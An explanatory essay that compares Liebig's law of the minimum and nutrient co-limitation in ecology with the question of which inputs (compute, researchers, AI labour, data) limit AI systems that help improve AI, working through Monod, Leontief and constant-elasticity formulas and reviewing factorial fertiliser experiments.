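# One Bottleneck or Several: What Limits AI Systems That Improve AI

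## What limits growth, and how AI improves AI

AI systems now do a large part of the work of improving AI. Better systems can take on more of that work, so progress might feed on itself, and people who study AI have argued for decades about how fast this could happen. The speed depends largely on what limits research, which takes people, computing power ("compute"), data and ideas. If one of these is much scarcer than the rest, adding more of the others may not help at all. If several limit progress together, adding more of any one may help a little, and adding more of all of them may help a great deal. Biologists have faced the same choice between models since the nineteenth century, when they were studying how fertiliser affects crop growth.

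### The law of the minimum and co-limitation

The German agricultural scientist Carl Sprengel developed the law of the minimum in the first half of the nineteenth century. The chemist Justus von Liebig made it popular, so it often goes by his name. The law holds that a plant's growth is set by the resource that is scarcest relative to the plant's need, whatever the total supply. A plant takes up far more nitrogen than zinc, so a field can hold much less zinc than nitrogen and still be short of nitrogen. The law matched farmers' experience that adding more of a nutrient the soil already had plenty of did not increase the crop, while adding the missing one did.

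Single limitation means that only one input limits growth at any moment, and adding any other does nothing. It is usually pictured as a barrel with staves of unequal length, one for each nutrient. The water level stands for growth, and it can rise only to the top of the shortest stave. (An American soils textbook printed this picture in 1912 and credited it to a Dr Dobenecks.) If someone lengthens the shortest stave, the water rises until it reaches the top of the next shortest. Ecologists call this pattern serial limitation, because a second input begins to limit growth only after the first is in good supply.

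Animal nutrition provides a very clear example. Animals build protein from amino acids, including some, called essential amino acids, that they cannot make. In feeding experiments at the University of Southern California in the 1940s, animals that lacked just one essential amino acid showed no net growth, no matter how much they got of the others. They also did not grow when they received the missing one several hours after the rest of the meal, because the body does not store an incomplete mixture.

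Plants in soil are often limited by more than one nutrient at once. Take a plant that is short of both nitrogen, which it needs for protein, and phosphorus, which it needs for DNA and cell membranes. Under single limitation, if nitrogen is the scarcer, adding nitrogen speeds growth and adding phosphorus alone does nothing. Under co-limitation, growth depends on both. The plant may grow somewhat faster with more of either nutrient alone, or it may grow faster only when the farmer adds both.

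If two staves of a strict barrel are equally short, a plant will respond to both nutrients together and to neither alone. A response to each nutrient alone is harder to explain with a barrel, because one nutrient must partly make up for a lack of the other. Plants can do this, for example by using spare nitrogen to build more of the enzymes that release phosphorus from dead matter in the soil.

### The AI research loop

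The corresponding picture for AI is a circle, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows in a series of diagrams. One trip around the circle goes as follows.

The process can start with research effort, the amount of research work that labour and compute produce together. Researchers think of a change to how a model trains, test it in experimental runs, and keep it if it works. The changes they keep raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. By one simple measure, the gains have been very large. Cunningham and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor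 of 700.

A laboratory then combines its algorithms with training compute and data to produce a more capable model. It uses that model for research, including writing code, running experiments and reading the results. This completes the loop by adding to the research effort, which until recently came only from people.

Each improvement also changes how hard the next one is to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that improvements get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research. When AI improves AI, each round therefore has to gain enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next.

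| Input | Its part in the loop | Where a laboratory gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Choose problems, design experiments, judge results | Hires them |
| AI labour | Writes code, runs and analyses experiments | Produces it, by running its own models |
| Experimental compute | Tests research ideas | Buys or rents it |
| Inference compute | Runs trained models, including those doing research | Buys or rents it |
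| Training compute | Trains a model for release | Buys or rents it |
| Data | Gives models the material they learn from | Buys some, makes some |
| Algorithms | Turn compute and data into capability | Produces them, through research |

The three kinds of compute differ more in use than in equipment, and laboratories divide their chips among them very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. The division can also shift quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

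Some rows of the table list inputs that a laboratory partly buys and the loop partly produces. The amount of AI labour depends on inference compute, which costs money, and its quality depends on the models, which the loop produces. Laboratories buy data from outside firms, but models can also generate it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, counts such synthetic data as software, together with training algorithms, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The division between data and algorithms also depends partly on how researchers classify progress. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers record as algorithmic progress comes from better data.

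Whether an input counts as fixed depends on the period considered. Compute is clearly a bought input over a few months, but less so over several years. Forethought describes two slower loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Revenue creates another loop, because a more capable model earns more money, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly under way inside individual firms, though outside investment still funds most of what laboratories spend.

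A laboratory that can buy its inputs has reason to spend its budget on whichever is scarcest until another is equally scarce. Organisms do much the same when they put more effort into obtaining a nutrient they lack. Anything that adapts in this way tends to end up with several inputs that are about equally scarce, so it may look co-limited even if only the scarcest input limits its growth at any given moment.

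### Recursive improvement, in theory and in 2026

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the passage, dispute the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine could do all the research, progress might still keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if the process ran short of something it could not make. They credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who extended Good's argument in the 2000s, with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and plausibly with coining it. Writers have since used the phrase for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, as most technologies do, to one that has fully automated it. Cunningham and colleagues prefer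 to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

As of late 2026, AI carries out much of the work of AI research but does little to direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll, the median respondent on its research teams estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. In April, the best Claude model achieved about a 52-fold speedup on a standing test that involves making a small training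 program run faster; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for each workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and someone had to step in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At both companies, people choose the problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

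Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. METR tried to measure progress itself in an 11-week study inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

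Taken at face value, a doubling of progress is small compared with the growth in agent use and code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the gap by noting that labour is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that better algorithms are only one input to better models. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to make researchers much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, says this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold speedup. The agreement is suggestive, but the tenfold figure comes from a formula that assumes labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

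### Two questions about limits

AI laboratories already discuss limits, mostly as if the scarcest input sets the pace. OpenAI writes that a failure at any part of the research process can constrain the whole loop, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which describes serial limitation. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. These are informed impressions from people close to the work, not tests, and they combine two questions that need separate answers.

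One question is which inputs would speed progress now if a laboratory had more of them. The other is whether an input that stays fixed while the others keep growing would eventually limit progress.

An input's effect on growth today can differ from its role in limiting growth later. Adding phosphorus may do nothing today for a plant that is short of nitrogen, but phosphorus may still limit the plant's growth once the farmer has spread enough nitrogen. Human researchers might be the opposite case, very valuable now but no limit on growth if AI comes to do everything they do. A strong response to one input today also does not rule out a ceiling set by another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a formula in which one unit of labour and one of compute give one unit of output. With compute held at one unit, adding labour raises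 output strongly at first and keeps raising it, but under the values chosen for the illustration output never passes about 32.

The debate about data is divided in the same way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data will slow the loop but not stop it.

Writers on AI mostly describe this in economic terms. They look for elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. They call two inputs substitutes if one can easily replace the other, and complements if it can't. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses these terms to address the "hot debates" over whether a shortage of compute would stop AI software from improving itself at a runaway pace. Explicit comparisons with Liebig's law are hard to find in this literature, and there may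 be none.

The connection lies in the mathematics and the design of tests. The law of the minimum treats inputs as what economists call perfect complements, which work only in fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. A fertiliser trial that tests nitrogen, phosphorus and both together has the same layout. These parallels are not evidence that laboratories behave like lakes or wheat fields. One clear difference is that wheat takes nitrogen and phosphorus from the soil without supplying more of either, whereas a better model supplies more research labour.

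## Writing the two models as equations

Single limitation and co-limitation can be written as one formula with different parameter values. Economists use the same formula for the inputs to AI research.

### The minimum function

With a single nutrient, microbiologists usually describe growth by the Monod model:

g = G × R / (R + K)

Here g is the growth rate, R is the concentration of the nutrient, and G is the growth rate when the nutrient is unlimited. K is the concentration at which the microbe grows at half of G. Doubling R almost doubles g when R is far below K, but adding more nutrient has almost no effect when R is far above K.

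Held and Manhart (2024), in *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, set out how ecologists extend this to two nutrients. Under the law of the minimum, one works out how fast the microbe would grow if each nutrient were the only scarce one, and takes the smaller answer:

g = G × min( R₁/(R₁ + K₁), R₂/(R₂ + K₂) )

The subscripts label the nutrients. If the first fraction is 0.3 and the second is 0.6, growth runs at 0.3 of its maximum, and adding more of the second nutrient doesn't change that. Adding the first nutrient helps until its fraction reaches 0.6, and then the second nutrient becomes the limit, a pattern called serial limitation.

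A simpler version applies to yield, the total biomass that a given supply can support:

y = min( s₁R₁, s₂R₂ )

Here R is the total amount supplied, and s is the biomass that one unit of the nutrient can support. Rate and yield can have different limits. Held and Manhart compare them to a car's speed and range. Air intake or drag typically limits the speed, and fuel or battery limits the range.

Economists call the yield version a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025), which models cell metabolism with a minimum function, refers to both Leontief and Liebig. The same kind of function can describe research. If every experiment takes one week of a researcher's time and 1,000 chip-hours, a laboratory with 50 researcher-weeks and 20,000 chip-hours can run 20 experiments, and 30 researcher-weeks go unused.

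### The additive model

The additive model is a simple formula for co-limitation:

g = G / (1 + K₁/R₁ + K₂/R₂)

The formula is easiest to understand in terms of time. If g is growth per hour, 1/g is the number of hours one unit of growth takes. In the formula, this is the sum of a fixed time, a wait for the first nutrient and a wait for the second. Each wait gets shorter as its nutrient becomes more plentiful. Shortening either wait speeds growth, so both nutrients limit growth at once, but even if the first wait disappears, the second remains.

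For example, let K₁/R₁ and K₂/R₂ both equal 1, so that growth runs at a third of its maximum. Doubling one nutrient raises growth by 20 percent, and doubling both raises it by 50 percent. An unlimited supply of one nutrient, with the other fixed, also raises growth by 50 percent, and that is as far as it can go. ("Additive" refers to the sum in the formula. The two effects don't simply add up, since 20 and 20 don't make 50.)

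Computer scientists use the same reasoning in Amdahl's law. If one stage takes up a fraction f of a job's total time, and that stage becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )

times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies this to AI agents that write hardware designs. If writing a design takes 20 percent of the time, an agent that writes 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. The 20 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the law for work that people share with AI agents, with the novel part of the work as the stage that agents cannot speed up.

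Amdahl's law assumes that the stages follow one another and that the job stays the same. In real work, though, stages often overlap, and people with faster tools may take on more routine problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits this second point to Gustafson's law.

The additive model and the minimum function are also related, because both can be derived by simplifying the same equations. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, start from the full set of standard chemical equations for an enzyme that must bind two substances before it can make biomass. If the enzyme always binds the substances in the same order, the result is the additive model. To get the minimum function, they calculate the rate twice, treating a different substance as unlimited each time, and keep the lower rate.

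Those two rates are the ceilings in the additive model, so the minimum function gets the ceilings right. It is least accurate when the two substances are about equally scarce. In the example with both ratios at 1, the minimum function gives growth at half the maximum, while the additive model gives a third. A more accurate model, which allows the enzyme to bind the substances in either order, gives two-fifths. On this account, single limitation is an approximation to co-limitation that works well when one input is much scarcer than the other. The derivation assumes that the chemistry of one enzyme scales up to a whole organism, and it can't show that research works the same way.

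Ecologists have other formulas for co-limitation. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, multiply the two Monod fractions instead of taking the smaller one, and this fitted their algae better than the minimum function did. Held and Manhart write that researchers can hardly tell the co-limitation formulas apart with existing data, and that it is unclear whether their differences matter biologically. In crop science, Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan show that three classic functions for crop growth, including Liebig's, are special cases of one model.

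### The same formula in economics

For yield, Held and Manhart give a formula with an adjustable degree of co-limitation, known as a generalized mean:

y = [ (s₁R₁)^q + (s₂R₂)^q ]^(1/q)

The exponent q is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the scarcer input dominates. With q = −10, inputs worth 1 and 2 enter the sum as 1 and 1/1,024, so the more plentiful one adds almost nothing. As q goes to minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum function. At q = −1, it adds reciprocals, as the additive model does, but without the fixed time.

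Economists call nearly the same expression a constant-elasticity production function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses it for research effort F, which depends on experimental compute C and labour L:

F = [ γC^q + (1 − γ)L^q ]^(1/q), with q = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. At σ = 0, it would not change the mix.

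The two formulas differ only in how their weights are written. Setting s₁ = γ^(1/q) and s₂ = (1 − γ)^(1/q) turns the ecologists' version into the economists'. Mulder (2007), in *Modeling the dynamics of nutrient limited consumer populations*, made this connection within ecology. Most models in that field assumed that animals need nutrients in fixed ratios, which Mulder identified with fixed proportions in economics. Mulder then used constant-elasticity functions for animals that can partly substitute carbon for another nutrient.

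All the cases fit on one scale:

| σ | q | Usual name | How the inputs combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Fixed proportions, or the minimum function | Only the scarcer one counts |
| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | Waiting times add up |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | They multiply: C^γ × L^(1 − γ) |
| Above 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Substitutes | Either can largely replace the other |
| ∞ | 1 | Perfect substitutes | Amounts add up |

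The ecologists' formula covers only the part of the scale below σ = 1, because it describes nutrients that an organism can't live without. If either input is missing, output is zero when σ is 1 or less, but not when σ is above 1. At σ = 2.58 with equal weights, a laboratory that had compute but no labour, human or AI, would still produce about 32 percent as much research effort as one that had a unit of each. That can't be right, so such a value is hard to believe at the extremes, though it may describe the mixes of compute and labour that laboratories have actually used.

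The economists' version also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the output. This doesn't hold in the Monod-based formulas, because growth can never exceed G. In the AI case, the output that doubles is research effort, not progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* allows twice the research effort to produce less than twice the progress, because people or AIs working in parallel may get in each other's way.

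### Adding one input while the other stays fixed

The settings differ in practice when one input grows and the other does not. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, so output starts at 1. At σ = 0.5, output is one divided by the average of the inputs' reciprocals. Doubling one input makes the reciprocals 1/2 and 1, which average 3/4, so output rises to 4/3, or about 1.33. The rest of the table uses the same method with other exponents.

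| Setting | One input × 2 | One input × 1,000 | Ceiling | Both inputs × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum function (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | about 2 | 2 | 2 |
| σ = 0.83 | 1.40 | about 10 | about 32 | 2 |
| σ = 1 | 1.41 | about 32 | none | 2 |
| σ = 2.58 | 1.47 | about 330 | none | 2 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates for AI research, 2.58 and a value close to zero. The row for σ = 0.83 matches Forethought's illustration of a ceiling.

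The most important row is σ = 0.5. When the inputs are in balance, a laboratory would gain by adding either one, which ecologists call co-limitation. But if one input stays fixed, output can't exceed twice its starting level, and a thousandfold increase in the other input brings it almost to that ceiling. So evidence that several inputs limit AI research today doesn't show that the research could keep accelerating with one of them fixed, and a future ceiling doesn't mean that only one input matters now.

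The doubling column also shows that a small increase in one input does little to distinguish most of the functions. All the results except the minimum function's lie between 1.33 and 1.47. Someone who doubled one input and saw output rise by 40 percent could safely reject the minimum function, but would need very precise measurements to tell whether output had a ceiling at 32 or no ceiling.

Whenever σ is below 1 there is a ceiling, and its height depends heavily on σ. With equal weights and the fixed input at 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 1.26 at σ = 0.25, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. A ceiling of 1.26 would stop a runaway process almost at once. A ceiling of 512 might have no practical effect for a long time, because something else would probably limit the process first. It is therefore more useful to ask how far σ is below 1, if it is below 1 at all, than to ask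 only whether research inputs are complements or substitutes.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Amdahl's law is the σ = 0.5 case with weights f and 1 − f. The ceiling is 2, as in the table, if the stage that gets faster takes half the time, and 10 if it takes 90 percent.

Economists who expect ceilings to matter often point to computers. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to compute. With equal weights, Cobb–Douglas would predict a ten-thousandfold gain, and σ = 0.5 would predict a doubling. The comparison is rough, since the true weights are unknown and it concerns people's work in general rather than AI research, but it makes easy substitution between computing power and human judgement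 look unlikely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such hard-to-replace tasks "weak links". When σ between tasks is below 1, even infinite output of most tasks gives finite production.

A ceiling can also rise without any increase in the fixed input, if fewer tasks depend on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The number of human researchers, L, stays fixed. Even with an unlimited supply of AI labour, research output cannot exceed

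L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the most that research can reach is four times what the researchers would produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is a hundred times. The limit rises so quickly for two reasons: fewer tasks need people, and the people who used to do the automated tasks can help with the rest.

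This is a strong argument against treating human labour as a permanent cap. It doesn't apply to experimental compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. If every new idea needs a test on scarce chips, AI that can do more of the thinking will not remove that need. But better experimental design might reduce it by getting more information from each test.

### How the limitation shifts between inputs

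Under constant returns, the inputs' own elasticities (not to be confused with σ) add up to 1, so each one can be read as that input's share of the limitation. For compute the share is

γC^q / [ γC^q + (1 − γ)L^q ]

and labour has the rest. With equal weights and equal inputs, each has a share of 50 percent at any σ above zero. The minimum function has no such split, and away from balance the scarcer input has the whole share.

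When labour grows and compute stays fixed, the change in their shares of the limitation depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 33 percent when labour doubles, to 9 percent when it grows tenfold, and to 0.1 percent when it grows a thousandfold, so the limitation moves to compute. At σ = 1, the shares never change. At σ = 2.58, labour's share rises to about 60 percent after a doubling and 99 percent after a thousandfold increase, so the fixed amount of compute hardly matters.

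What limits microbial growth may shift in the same gradual way. Yamagishi (2024) argues that as one nutrient becomes more available, a cell gradually runs short of other resources, which then also limit growth. This can be pictured as a terraced version of Liebig's barrel. Each additional limit makes growth respond less to the first nutrient, and adding one of the other resources should raise growth again. *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws* suggests using such responses to infer which resources were limiting growth.

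Microbiologists also measure limitation by degree. *Nutrient Colimitation as a Quantitative, Dynamic Property of Microbial Populations* (Held, Krishna et al., 2024) defines a "limitation coefficient" for how strongly each nutrient limits growth and an "effective number of limiting processes" to measure co-limitation. These measures use a continuous scale instead of a choice between one bottleneck and several.

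If the measured elasticities add up to less than 1, something else may be limiting growth. In the additive model with both ratios at 1, each nutrient has an elasticity of one third. The remaining third comes from the fixed time, which neither nutrient can shorten. In AI research, a similar shortfall could mean that the measurement left out an input, such as data, or that returns to scale are not constant. The shortfall alone therefore does not identify a missing input.

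In a competitive market, a firm's spending gives another way to find the shares, because the firm pays for each input according to what a little more of it would add to output. Jones and Tonetti show that each input's share of costs then follows the same formula, with the exponent (σ − 1)/σ. Spending can therefore be a rough guide to what limits output, if the firm can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If a laboratory can't get more chips at any price, its spending on them may understate how much they limit its work.

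Compute and labour can have very unequal shares even when neither puts a ceiling on output. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a Cobb–Douglas function to five decades of AI research output, with an elasticity of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. With these elasticities, doubling compute would raise output by about 15 percent, and doubling labour by about 74 percent. A thousand times more compute with the same labour would give only about four times the output.

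A thousand times more labour with the same compute would give about 250 times the output. This prediction assumes that σ is exactly 1, which keeps labour's share at 80 percent however much labour there is. If σ were 0.5 and labour started with the same 80 percent share, the thousandfold increase would raise output only about fivefold.

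## How ecologists test for co-limitation and what they found

The formulas for single limitation and co-limitation give different predictions for adding one input, the other, or both. Ecologists have tried all three with nitrogen and phosphorus in lakes, seas, forests and tundra, and have published enough results to count how often each pattern occurs. Co-limitation is common in these results, though how common depends on the definition. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with only four treatments.

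### The factorial experiment

In a factorial experiment, an ecologist might divide plots of grassland into four groups, leave one alone, and add nitrogen to the second, phosphorus to the third and both to the fourth. The ecologist later measures how much plant matter each plot holds. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) compiled trials that lasted about a week on average for floating algae and about six years for tundra.

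Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) set out rules for diagnosing limitation from the four measurements in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*. In an invented example, untreated plots hold 100 units of biomass, plots with added nitrogen hold 150, those with added phosphorus hold 110, and those with both hold 220.

The first step is to compare each treatment with the untreated plots. Under the rules, a rise counts as a response only if it is greater than 38.5 percent. Nitrogen alone raised biomass by 50 percent, which counts. Phosphorus alone raised it by 10 percent, which doesn't. The two together raised it by 120 percent, which does. (The published method compares logarithms of the ratios, with a threshold of about 0.326, but the answer is the same.)

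The next step is to ask whether the nutrients did more together than their separate effects would suggest. The separate gains were 50 and 10, so simple addition predicts a gain of 60. The real gain was 120. The excess, as a fraction of the untreated biomass, is

(220 + 100 − 150 − 110) / 100 = 0.60

The combined effect is also above 0.385, so it is synergistic, or "super-additive". Nitrogen had an effect on its own but phosphorus did not, and adding both had a much larger effect than adding either one alone. This pattern is called serial limitation, with nitrogen as the first limit.

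Changing one of the four figures is enough to produce each of the other classes.

| Class | Nothing added | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Both | What the plants respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial limitation | 100 | 150 | 110 | 220 | One nutrient alone, then the other once the first is there |
| Single limitation | 100 | 150 | 110 | 170 | One nutrient alone, with little extra from the other |
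| Independent co-limitation | 100 | 150 | 145 | 220 | Each nutrient alone |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 100 | 120 | 110 | 220 | Only the two together |

Harpole and colleagues count only independent and simultaneous co-limitation as co-limitation in the strict sense. They exclude serial limitation, even though it is synergistic, because only one nutrient limits growth at a time, as the law of the minimum requires. Independent co-limitation isn't always synergistic, since the combined gain can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

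### What 641 experiments found

Harpole and colleagues applied these rules to 641 published experiments on whole communities of plants or algae in fresh water, in the sea and on land.

| Result | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% |
| Negative response | 95 | 15% |
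| No response | 131 | 20% |

Strict co-limitation accounts for 179 of the experiments, or 28 percent. Harpole and colleagues treat the law of the minimum as a null hypothesis, to be kept until the data contradict it, and conclude that the data do so in at least one case in four. But the same table also supports the law, which predicts serial and single limitation. These account for 236 experiments, or 37 percent. Excluding experiments with negative responses or no response, 57 percent show serial or single limitation and 43 percent show strict co-limitation. Given these figures, Harpole and colleagues accept that the law has some practical use, though they doubt that it is adequate for whole communities.

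Much of the disagreement is about how to read simultaneous co-limitation. A barrel with two equally short staves behaves this way, and Harpole and colleagues grant that one could call it a special case of the law, though not in the law's usual sense. Independent co-limitation does contradict the law, but only 65 experiments, a tenth of the total, showed it, so the share that clearly contradicts the law is well below 28 percent. Still, defending the law requires explaining why two nutrients were about equally limiting in 114 separate experiments. Plants that put more effort into obtaining whatever they lack would tend to produce such ties, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

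These results depend on the 38.5 percent threshold. To choose it, Harpole and colleagues took the 124 experiments that reported how much their replicates varied, classified them with a conventional significance test, and looked for the single cut-off that best reproduced that classification. They call the choice arbitrary, as any such cut-off is, and they tested others. Raising the threshold from 5 percent to more than 200 percent lowers the share of strict co-limitation from about 40 percent to about 25 percent.

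The threshold also changes the mix within that share. A low threshold puts many more experiments in the independent class, because small responses to each nutrient alone begin to count, while a high one moves experiments towards simultaneous co-limitation or no response. The law can't explain independent co-limitation, so the case against the law looks stronger if the small responses are real than if they are noise. More precise experiments would probably find more small responses.

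Harpole and colleagues also report some form of synergy in 54 percent of the experiments. This figure includes serial limitation, so it shouldn't be read as a rate of co-limitation. Simultaneous co-limitation, serial limitation and the 36 super-additive cases of independent co-limitation add up to only 45 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the experiments with negative responses may account for it. In 59 of those, one nutrient alone reduced growth and adding both reversed the loss, which could also count as synergy.

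Whether two effects count as synergistic also depends on the scale. Suppose nitrogen doubles biomass, phosphorus doubles it, and both together quadruple it. In units of biomass, the combined gain is 300 percent, above the 200 percent that addition predicts. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up exactly, so there is no synergy. Harpole and colleagues used plain biomass for this step. They report that Allgeier and colleagues analysed part of the same collection on a logarithmic scale and found that antagonistic responses, where the nutrients do less together than expected, were the most common.

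Neither the minimum function nor the additive model allows growth to fall when a nutrient becomes more plentiful, so neither can explain the negative responses. Simple poisoning seems to explain few of them. It would be expected to keep biomass below the untreated level even when both nutrients were added, and only 14 experiments showed that pattern. Harpole and colleagues think a nutrient imbalance is more likely. A plant that takes up too much of one nutrient may worsen its internal shortage of the other. They also mention that fertiliser can attract more grazing animals, dry out the soil or make it more acidic.

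Co-limitation was more common at sites where total nitrogen and phosphorus were low, and single or serial limitation where they were high. The ratio of the two nutrients didn't predict the results, though co-limitation might be expected where the ratio is close to what plants need. Harpole and colleagues suggest that this is because total nitrogen and phosphorus include forms that plants can't use. The test was also fairly small, since at most 115 experiments had data on the ratio. The proportions of each class were similar in fresh water, in the sea and on land, which is surprising given the old rule of thumb that phosphorus limits lakes while nitrogen limits the sea and the land.

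Longer experiments more often found independent co-limitation. What limits growth can change during an experiment. In one hay meadow, extra nitrogen increased growth at first, but the effect disappeared over 17 years, possibly because potassium had become scarce. Whether nitrogen appeared to limit growth therefore depended on when researchers measured it.

### Averages, oceans and streams

The 641 experiments are a subset of a larger collection that Elser and colleagues had analysed four years earlier. It held 1,069 experiments, with 653 in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. Elser and colleagues averaged the responses rather than sorting the experiments into classes. They found that nitrogen and phosphorus had about equal effects in fresh water and on land, while nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. In all three environments, adding both nutrients produced a much larger response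 than adding either alone.

An average of this kind can't show whether any particular lake is co-limited. Suppose nitrogen alone doubles growth in half the lakes, phosphorus alone doubles it in the other half, and no lake responds to the second nutrient. Averaging the logarithms of the responses, as Elser and colleagues did, would make each nutrient appear to raise growth by about 41 percent and the two together appear to double it. The average suggests co-limitation even though each lake has a single limit. The later classification was therefore worth doing, but because the two analyses share most of their data, they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

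Elser and colleagues took the synergy as a sign of something close to serial limitation. They thought the most likely mechanism was that adding one nutrient soon makes the other the limit. For that to happen so often, supplies of the two must be closely balanced, relative to what organisms need, in most environments. Where they are, a strict law of the minimum is compatible with the finding that adding nitrogen and phosphorus together does far more than adding either alone.

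More recently, Held and Manhart compiled 71 tests on microbes in natural habitats, most of them aquatic, and 55 percent reported co-limitation. They compare this with the 28 percent from 2011 and suggest that ecologists are finding co-limitation more often as evidence accumulates. But the percentages measure different things, because the 2011 figure comes from applying a single rule to every experiment, while the newer one relies on the conclusions reported in each study. Researchers in some of the newer studies may also have tested for co-limitation where they already suspected it. Held and Manhart think the true rate is higher still, because an experiment has to start from the right concentrations to detect co-limitation, and because natural supplies are patchy in space and time.

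Their compilation also includes reports of co-limitation involving iron, manganese, and cobalt or vitamin B12, which contains cobalt, in the surface ocean, the habitat where biologists have studied co-limitation most. Researchers have tested and reported the pair of nitrogen and phosphorus most often, followed by nitrogen and iron. Held and Manhart single out a 2023 global analysis by Browning and Moore, who combined chemical data with shipboard experiments in which researchers add nutrients to seawater and watch how the algae respond. Browning and Moore concluded that algae in the open ocean are commonly co-limited.

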